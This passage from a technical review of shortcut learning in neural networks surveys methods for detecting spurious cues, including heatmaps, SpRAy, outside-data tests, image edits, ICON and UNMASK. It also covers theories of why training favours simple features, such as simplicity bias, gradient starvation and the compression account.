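LIME also cannot explain a rule that depends on the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no single patch is responsible for the label. LIME was slow, too, taking about ten minutes in 2016 to explain one prediction by a large image network.

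#### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Nobody can look carefully at thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a way to summarise them. They made each heatmap by starting from the model's output and working backwards, dividing the score at each stage among the parts that had contributed to it. Every pixel ends up with a share R, and the shares add up to the output:

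Σ Rₚ = f(x)

They compared two classifiers trained on the PASCAL photographs, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some images, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the watermark mentioned earlier, a tag naming their source.

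Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" response but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

One method covers a whole category by computing a heatmap for every image and clustering similar heatmaps, so that a person only has to interpret a few groups. Applied to horse photographs, it produced four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

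The method, called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The heatmaps for some aeroplane photographs highlighted the edges. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the photographs to fit, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

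#### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one category.

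In one study, researchers tested whether a model relied on a cue by adding the cue to images that the model had put in other categories and counting how often the model's answer changed to the cue's category. They classed a model as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it both for models that relied on the tag and for normal models. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Across four heatmap methods, average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for reliant models and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. A person who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn little about whether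 the model used it. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew about the cue.

Someone who does not suspect the tag might look only at images without it. On these images, three of the four methods gave similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 between the heatmaps of reliant and normal models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the problem. On their scale, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. This difference is hard to use in practice because it does not reveal its cause, and people checking a model rarely have a normal version to compare it with.

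Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about spurious cues, the median rating of a model that relied on them was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. In TCAV, the user names a concept and measures how much the model's output depends on it.

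*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to score explanations in the same situation and concluded, more favourably, that some may be effective for unknown cues. The aeroplane padding is a real example of a cue nobody had suspected. It took a systematic analysis of the heatmaps to find it and an experiment with different padding to confirm it.

### Outside data and edited images

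Testing a model on data from a different source can reveal a shortcut even when researchers don't know which cue to look for. Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did it for COVID-19 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Several research groups had reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

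DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a training set by combining 408 positive X-rays, from scientific papers and websites, with negative ones from the much larger NIH collection. Networks trained on these data lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

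A drop like this can have other causes. For example, some of the Spanish patients who tested positive might not have had visible signs of the disease in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs, and the drop remained. It also remained with simpler models.

Heatmaps gave some clues to the cause by highlighting the lungs in some images and, in others, the corners, the diaphragm or the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then trained another pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

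Finally, the researchers edited images by hand, swapping the side markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these swaps had a larger effect. The figures come from a single pair of images, but they show directly that the marker influenced the prediction.

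An outside test also misses shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals, so a good score doesn't prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If the disease is more common in men at both, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The patient's position in the image also differed between positive and negative cases, and the difference was similar in the two datasets.

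These faults may not have harmed patients. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one model had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

#### Adding one disease at a time

Adding a disease to an X-ray by hand is hard, unlike swapping a marker. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines an image generator trained on chest X-rays with an image-editing tool. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short description such as "right upper lobe mass", and RoentMod adds the finding. It is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

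Cooke and colleagues started with X-rays that showed no disease and made six versions of each, with one condition added to each version. They then ran four existing diagnostic models on the images. If a model recognises each condition by its own signs, adding fluid to the lungs should not change its prediction for a hernia. In all four models, adding one condition changed the predictions for the others. The models may have learned that patients with one visible illness often have several, which is true in hospital records but does not help identify a particular illness.

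This conclusion depends on the quality of the edits. Two radiology readers examined 800 edited images between them and judged about 93% realistic. For the six conditions Cooke and colleagues kept in the study, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other conditions. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images may have been right. The effect on unrelated conditions such as hernias is better evidence of a shortcut, although the edits might also contain changes too subtle for radiologists to see.

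### Reading the network's activations

Researchers can also look for a cue inside the network, for example by training a probe to predict a patient's sex or the type of scanner from the activations. However, the network may not use the information a probe finds.

A network can carry information through its early layers and discard it before the output, so a probe can detect information that the output doesn't depend on. Cues also overlap. Suppose a network estimates age from a brain scan. Its activations will contain a lot of information about age, and employment status is related to age, so a probe can predict whether someone has a job even if the network has learned nothing about employment.

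Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tried to separate these cases. Their method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each cue explains once the other cues have been taken into account. It requires a set of images with labels for each cue and for the outcome that the model predicts, and it works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and record the activations at one layer.
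2. Find the combination of cues that varies most closely with the activations, remove its contribution, and repeat with what is left.
3. Within each combination, rank the cues by weight. Credit the highest-ranked cue with all the variation it can explain, the next with whatever it adds, and so on.
4. Add up each cue's credit and report the remainder as unexplained.

The shares for the cues, the outcome and the unexplained part always add up to 1, so researchers can follow a cue from layer to layer.

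To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained one skin-cancer model on ordinary images and others on images where some melanomas had an artificial microscope lens around them. They audited the first model on test images in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas. Its training images did not include the lens, so it could not have learned to rely on it. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a probe's score for the lens rose to 12% of the total for all cues, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In the models trained with the lens, ICON's score at the output rose to 43% as the lens became more common in the training images.

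Rane and colleagues also applied the method to a model trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans. The model was right 60.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. According to ICON, its output depended mainly on the person's sex, while the probe also gave high scores to body mass index and several other cues. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may be due to the smaller size of the balanced sample.

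Retraining was an important check because step 3 is a convention. When two cues explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one, and the data alone cannot show whether that is correct. If a real sign of binge drinking were correlated with sex, ICON could therefore attribute their shared variation to sex.

On a model that estimated age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest among the cues other than age. ICON attributed almost none of the variation in the output to employment status and about 77% to age. Scanner-related cues appeared in the early layers but explained very little of the variation in the output. Statistical tests supported this result, detecting a small dependence on the three cues that ICON had ranked highest after age, which included the date of the scan.

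About 22% of the variation in the age model's output remained unexplained. It could come from a cue missing from the list of 30, or from one the method missed because it detects only linear relationships. ICON cannot distinguish between these two cases, so it can show that something is missing but cannot identify it.

*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much each neuron depends on spurious features. The study found that networks only partly separate these features from others, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. Switching off high-scoring neurons might therefore also remove useful information.

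### Auditing the dataset

Some checks can be run on the training data without a finished model. The partial-input tests on SNLI were an early example. A spurious feature can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can detect it in the input, and an audit can measure both conditions.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported in August 2026 on G-AUDIT, a tool developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the attributes most likely to cause bias. In a set of health records, it rated clinical specialty as more likely to cause bias than patients' sex or race for several tasks. People checking for bias might well have tested for race and sex but not image width. However, the tool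 can rank only recorded attributes.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check for properties that nobody has recorded. The researchers trained networks, called detectives, to recognise one image property each, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective's output could separate the positive from the negative images in a COVID-19 dataset, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. The method cannot rule out shortcuts based on properties for which no detective has been trained.

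Some cues are invisible to people. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. Networks identified with 100% accuracy which of four devices had produced an image, even when the devices were the same model. The researchers then trained networks to detect artery disease while varying how strongly the device correlated with the patient's health. When the two were correlated, the networks used the device's signature as a shortcut. An audit can show that images carry such a signature, but showing that networks use it as a shortcut required training models. The study covered only four devices and two groups of patients, so it does not show how common the problem is.

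### Candidate cues from a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process for text, from suggesting cues to testing whether a model uses them. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for negative words in the hypothesis.
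2. The system runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that predict a label. Each pattern has to pass again on a separate part of the data.
3. It looks at examples where a pattern suggests one label but another is correct, and checks whether the classifier chooses the suggested label unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program from the first stage confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. The system then measures how far the classifier's probability for the suggested label has fallen.

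On MultiNLI, the first stage produced 625 suggestions, and the system selected 10 to test on classifiers. Tests confirmed that BERT used 9 and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough training, used 6. The patterns included negative words and several forms of word overlap, the cues that Gururangan, McCoy and their colleagues had described in 2018 and 2019. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 percentage points. Finding known cues is a useful check on the system, but weak evidence that it can find new ones, because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of the known cues.

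Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise the one pattern that failed on both classifiers, a premise with a word like "always" and a hypothesis with a word like "never". Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, so they take its failure as proof that a cue can be strong in the data without the model using it. But removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. It also occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

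In film reviews, words such as "excellent" strongly predicted a positive label, but rewriting reviews to remove them while keeping the sentiment changed the classifier's predicted probability by less than one point on average. The classifier did not depend on those words when the rest of the review conveyed the same opinion. None of the 13 patterns tested on two sets of reviews passed.

The system also did well on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect abuse. It found patterns covering six of the eight demographic groups labelled in the dataset, missing only "male" and "female", without being told to look for such groups.

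UNMASK's edits do not always preserve the correct label; in a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 did. An edit can also change other features of the text, and when several patterns appeared together, the system usually removed them all at once. The measured effect may therefore exaggerate each pattern's importance. UNMASK cannot find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or writing style.

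### Comparing the methods

| Method | Must someone suspect the cue beforehand? | Does it show that the model uses the cue? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | No, but people often miss cues they do not expect | No, since heatmaps can highlight a cue that the model ignores | Up to ten minutes per image with LIME in 2016, plus people's time |
| Grouped heatmaps (SpRAy) | No, but someone has to interpret the groups | Only with a follow-up edit | A heatmap for every image in a category |
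| Outside data | No | It shows that something failed to carry over, but not what | A second labelled dataset |
| Edited images | Yes | Yes, if the edit changes nothing else | Under two seconds per image with RoentMod, plus expert checks |
| Probes | Yes | No | Labels for the cue |
| ICON | The cue has to be on the list | It gives evidence that needs a follow-up test | A few hundred images with labels for every cue |
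| Dataset audits | The cue has to be recorded or have a detector | No | Often no trained model, but good records or detectors |
| UNMASK | No, but a short program has to be able to express it | Yes, though often for several cues together | Many calls to language models |

The most convincing findings used one method to find a possible cue and a second to change that cue while trying to leave everything else alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag with heatmaps and then pasted it onto an image of a car. DeGrave and colleagues noticed the side markers in heatmaps and then swapped them. UNMASK runs a statistical search and then edits the text. Pfungst also changed a suspected cue in this way when he put blinders on the horse.

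## Why training settles on the simplest cue, 2017–2026

Changing a cue and checking whether the output changes can show that a model uses the cue, but not why training settled on it. One reason is that cues such as the background in Waterbirds predict the correct label for most training examples. But networks also settle on a simple cue when a harder one in the same data predicts the label equally well, and sometimes when the harder one predicts it better.

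### Simple patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real images with how they learn noise, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Noise has no pattern that carries over from one example to the next, so a network can fit it only by memorising each example. On real images, the networks learned simple patterns first and memorised individual examples later.

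One likely reason training settles on the simplest cue is that each step adds up corrections from many examples. If a thousand pictures of aeroplanes have a blue background, their corrections all push the parameters towards using that background, while an oddity in one picture affects only that picture's correction.

Many researchers welcomed this simplicity bias because it could explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. A simple pattern shared by many examples will probably hold for the next one too. This reasoning assumes that the next example comes from the same source as the training data. A simple shared pattern can be incidental, such as a blue background, and may not hold in data from elsewhere.

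### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) noted in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that nobody had precisely defined "simple". They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two categories using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if one category has values above zero and the other has values below, and four if the categories alternate in five bands along a line.

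Shah and colleagues then built images by stacking an MNIST digit, the easy half, on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the hard half. One category paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time between images. Shuffling the digits made the outputs unrelated to the label, but shuffling the photographs had no effect.

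A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%, so the photographs were a useful cue. However, the digits were slightly better in practice, so this experiment does not quite show a choice between equally good cues.

Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data, in which each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number separated the categories with a single cut, and each of the other 49 separated them in five bands. Any of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly, yet the trained networks used only the simple one. The result was the same with 249 five-band numbers. When the researchers removed the simple number, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100% accuracy using the five-band numbers, so they were able to learn them.

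In another version, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature (now with seven bands) could classify them all. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help. The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98.4% or higher, which suggests they had memorised many of the exceptions, as large networks may do on Waterbirds.

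Simplicity bias is harder to show in ordinary photographs, because nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to recognise a bird by its shape. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that demonstrations use partly artificial images because researchers have no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer and show that those networks have the bias.

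### How an easy feature starves a harder one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general explanation. The basic mechanism appears in a model with only two features.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model compute a score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an easy feature x₁ and a hard feature x₂. The model gives the correct label the probability

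p = 1 / (1 + exp(−y f))

and training minimises −log p, the usual loss for classification (cross-entropy). For one example, a training step changes each weight by

Δwⱼ = η (1 − p) y xⱼ

where η is the learning rate. The factor 1 − p is the error signal, and both weights share it. Once the model is confident of the correct label, the error signal is close to zero and both weights almost stop changing. It makes no difference which feature produced the confidence.

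Suppose that the easy feature x₁ is always 4y and the hard feature x₂ is always y, where y is the label. Both features predict the label perfectly. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes w₁ four times as much as w₂, so w₁ = 4w₂ throughout. The score in favour of the correct label is then 4w₁ + w₂ = 17w₂, of which the easy feature contributes 16w₂. The table compares this with training on the hard feature alone.

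| Confidence in the correct label | Error signal | Weight on the hard feature, both present | Weight on the hard feature, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.27 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.41 | 6.91 |

When the model is 99% confident, the hard feature has one seventeenth of the weight it would have had alone. If a shifted test reverses the easy feature, the score for the correct label becomes −16 × 0.27 + 0.27, about −4.05, and the model is 98% confident of the wrong answer. If the test removes the easy feature, the model gives the right answer with only 57% confidence, so a little noise could change the answer.

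Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation as a trained model responding less to one feature when another gets stronger. In the example, raising the easy feature's size from 2 to 4 lowers the hard feature's weight from 0.92 to 0.27, measured when the model reaches 99% confidence. They prove a similar result for very wide networks with two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples.

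They also show that a small change in the data can trigger the effect. They trained a network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the groups slightly so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several common ways of discouraging overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

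#### Coloured digits

Pezeshki and colleagues also used Colored MNIST, a popular test in which a model classifies digits as below five or not. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test.

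This result is weaker evidence of a bias towards simple features than it may seem. A quarter of the images in the dataset were deliberately mislabelled, so the shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Like the doctors' ink marks on skin lesions, colour was the better cue in training, so a learner without that bias would also have used it.

#### When starvation helps

Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network is trained on a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Following the arrows always gives the right answer in the book, so training has no errors left to correct and the network never learns chess. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network doesn't also learn the game.

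Animals sometimes learn in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues mention the "blocking effect", in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

Starvation can also be useful when the strong feature works on the test data, because leaving the weaker features unlearned may protect the network from overfitting. Even when the harder feature has little effect on the output, the network may still represent it, since probes can often find it in the activations.

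### How predictive a feature is, and how available

The worked example made one feature "easy" by making it larger, but other properties can also make a feature easy. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group such properties under the name availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They distinguish this from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label.

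In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually favoured the feature that a linear classifier could more easily read from their activations before training. In some cases, a network relied on a less predictive feature because that feature was linearly related to the label.

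Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied the two properties separately. In their artificial data, the core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut did so at most 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size. Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because two imperfect cues together can be better than one. They therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on it and subtracted this from the network's reliance:

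shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

When two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and linear models showed little of it.

That last result seems to conflict with the worked example, where a linear model still gave most of the weight to the larger feature. The data probably explain the difference. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the categories overlap, so no linear rule gets every example right. A linear model then has one best setting, and enough training will reach it whatever the size of the features. In the worked example, both features always predict the right category, so training never reaches a final setting and the proportions set at the start persist.

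Availability also mattered in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a standard network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels. In a version of Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy. A background may become a shortcut partly because it fills most of the picture.

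### Cues with high variance and low frequency

Three studies from 2026 try to identify what makes a cue available. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how a training step on one example changes the network's output on others. For very wide networks trained with squared error, the kernel divides learning into separate patterns. The error that remains along each pattern after time t is proportional to

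exp(−η λ t)

where λ is a number called the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with a large eigenvalue is learned quickly. If a shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times that of the core feature, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error along the shortcut, it has removed only 37% along the core feature.

Lim and colleagues show that patterns shared by large clusters of training examples have large eigenvalues. These patterns can also keep more influence after training ends. For a linear model and clusters that point in unrelated directions, the weight on a cluster's pattern is

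w = π m / (σ² + π m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the scatter of examples within clusters. As an illustration, let m be 1 and compare a cluster with 47.5% of the data with one that has 2.5%. If the scatter is 0.5, the large cluster gets about ten times the weight of the small one. If the scatter is 0.001, the weights differ by only about 4%. Rare exceptions to a shortcut therefore count for little when examples vary a lot, as photographs do.

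This result also shows that gradient starvation cannot explain every preference for a shortcut. In the analysis with squared error, the model learns each pattern independently, so learning one cannot hinder learning another, but the shortcut still has more influence. Other researchers had attributed shortcuts to the way cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues found that the preference for the shortcut can remain even when a penalty controls the margin.

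They also tested a standard image network on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. On both, the shortcut was less predictive than the true label but more closely matched the patterns that the kernel learns fastest.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, point to variance, or how much a feature makes the inputs differ. In their coloured digits, colour accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variance and the digit's category for 16.61%, and the network learned colour first. Large differences between pictures are convenient cues, and they often come from lighting, background or colour.

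#### Shading in pictures of fabric and tissue

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in real images. An image's low frequencies are gradual changes such as shading, and its high frequencies are fine detail. The study covered subjects where fine detail should matter most, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks trained on these images got most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies.

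The researchers then removed those frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where the overall shape of an object is more useful, the gain on ordinary images was only 0.6%.

Accuracy rose even though the researchers had removed information. This resembles Shah and colleagues' result with the 95% feature, but in real pictures. Removing the shading may also have made training easier in other ways, so shortcuts may not account for the whole gain. One drawback was that networks that had learned to use fine detail sometimes lost more accuracy on blurred test images than networks that relied on shading, which lost little.

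### The cost of describing a rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account that predicts when a network will change from one cue to another. As an illustration, two people have the same set of pictures, and one has to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first send a rule for predicting the labels and then only the corrections the rule needs. If the rule gives a label probability q, that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%.

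A simple rule is cheap to send but needs more corrections. The best rule p is the one that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictions. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the data, so the best rule can change as N increases.

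Marty and colleagues consider three kinds of rule. A shortcut uses a simple cue, such as the background, while a robust rule uses the core features. An environment-reading rule identifies where an example came from and then uses whatever correlations hold there. For example, a model might identify the hospital from an X-ray and then apply cues specific to that hospital.

In an illustration with invented numbers, the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per example, the robust rule takes 1,000 and 0.1, and the environment-reading rule takes 5,000 and 0.02.

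| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 | 5,020 |
| 2,250 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 5,045 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 | 5,200 |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 21,000 | 9,000 |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it has the shorter total description after 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 examples. The environment-reading rule takes another 4,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.08 bits per example, so it has the shortest total after 4,000 / 0.08 = 50,000 examples. The robust rule has the shortest total only between those two dataset sizes.

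#### Testing the predictions

Ordinary training does not explicitly minimise this quantity, so experiments are needed to show whether networks behave as if it did. Marty and colleagues tested this with their own coloured digits. In the first test, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. In the second, they changed 15% of the labels, so that shape was right at most 85% of the time, and made colour useless on its own. But a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which of two environments the image came from, and within each environment colour always gave the right label. To combine colour with the pattern, a network had to memorise 50 patterns for each environment.

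Applying the theory requires a value for L(p), which nobody can read directly from a network. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on data where only one feature was informative. They added up the extra errors, measured in bits, that the networks made on new examples before fully learning the feature. A feature that a network learns from a few examples therefore has a low L(p).

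They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with all the features present. In the first test, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when they had more data. In the second, they relied on shape at intermediate sizes and switched to the environment patterns when data were plentiful. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the theory predicts, the networks needed less data to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more data to switch to the environment patterns when there were more patterns to memorise.

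The switches were more gradual than predicted, because real networks can use two features at once. The theory measures a feature's simplicity by how quickly a network learns it alone, and uses those results to predict which feature a network will use when both are available. It therefore does not explain why some features are easy to learn. The tests used a small network and very simple pictures, and measuring simplicity this way for a large model would require training it many times.

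### Whether more data removes shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that making a dataset larger, even by orders of magnitude, does not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because large collections have systematic biases too. The compression account suggests that the effect of more data depends on the shortcut.

If the shortcut has no exceptions, more data of the same kind will not help. The stars and moons were such a case, because location always matched the category. In the invented example, if the shortcut needs 0.2 extra bits per example instead of 0.5, the first switch comes at 9,000 examples instead of 2,250. At 0.1 bits, the shortcut predicts the labels as well as the robust rule, so the switch never happens.

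If the shortcut does have exceptions, more data should help, because the number of exceptions grows with the dataset. A version of Waterbirds ten times as large, collected in the same way, would have about 2,400 exceptions instead of 240. The background would match the bird as often as before, so Geirhos and colleagues would be right that the shortcut opportunity remained, but a model that relied only on the background would misclassify ten times as many training examples.

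Beyond some point, more data may make a network less robust, because learning the peculiarities of each source becomes worthwhile. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes keep a network using the robust rule. This would be hard in practice, since the right limit depends on features that developers may not know about.

More varied data should help more reliably than more of the same data. If new sources made the shortcut wrong more often, so that it required 0.9 extra bits per example instead of 0.5, the first switch in the example would come after 1,125 training examples instead of 2,250. Earlier training on other data could have a similar effect by making the robust rule easier to learn. If that rule took 300 bits to learn instead of 1,000, the switch would come after 500 training examples.

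The coloured digits support this account, but there is less evidence from realistic images. Networks trained on the collection of 350,000 fabric pictures in Şirin and colleagues' study still relied on shading, which supports Geirhos and colleagues' view that a large dataset alone is not enough to prevent shortcuts. Finding out whether the dataset's size at least weakened the shortcut would require comparing networks trained on different amounts of the same data.

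Lim and colleagues analyze a linear model with practically unlimited data. The shortcut keeps its influence because the best linear rule uses it. More data can lead training to the best rule the model can express, but that rule may still include the shortcut.

### Whether a network can leave a shortcut

Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size. A single network that learns a shortcut early in training has to unlearn it, or at least learn something stronger.

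Some networks come to rely less on the simplest cue as training continues. On Waterbirds, full training raised worst-group accuracy far above its level after a single pass through the data. On Li and colleagues' coloured digits, shape overtook colour later in training. But *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), which used images like Shah and colleagues', with digits stacked on photographs, found that accuracy on a shifted test did not rise in the later stages of training.

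Gradient starvation may explain the difference. Colour was wrong for about 10% of Li and colleagues' images, so those images still produced an error signal that could teach the network about shape. When a shortcut is never wrong, the network has almost no error left to learn from. Adding random noise to the pixels increased the network's bias towards colour, possibly because it could memorise the noise in the exceptions instead of learning shape. Li and colleagues also argue that a network that learns a great deal from a shortcut early in training becomes very difficult to correct.

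Research on critical learning periods provides more direct evidence that early training can have lasting effects. The term comes from biology, where one example is a child with an uncorrected vision problem in one eye, who may never see well with that eye even if the problem is treated later. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille and colleagues (2017) trained networks first on blurred images and then on sharp ones. The longer the blur lasted, the lower the networks' final accuracy. They also blurred the images for 40 passes through the data at different points in training to find out when the networks were most sensitive to blur.

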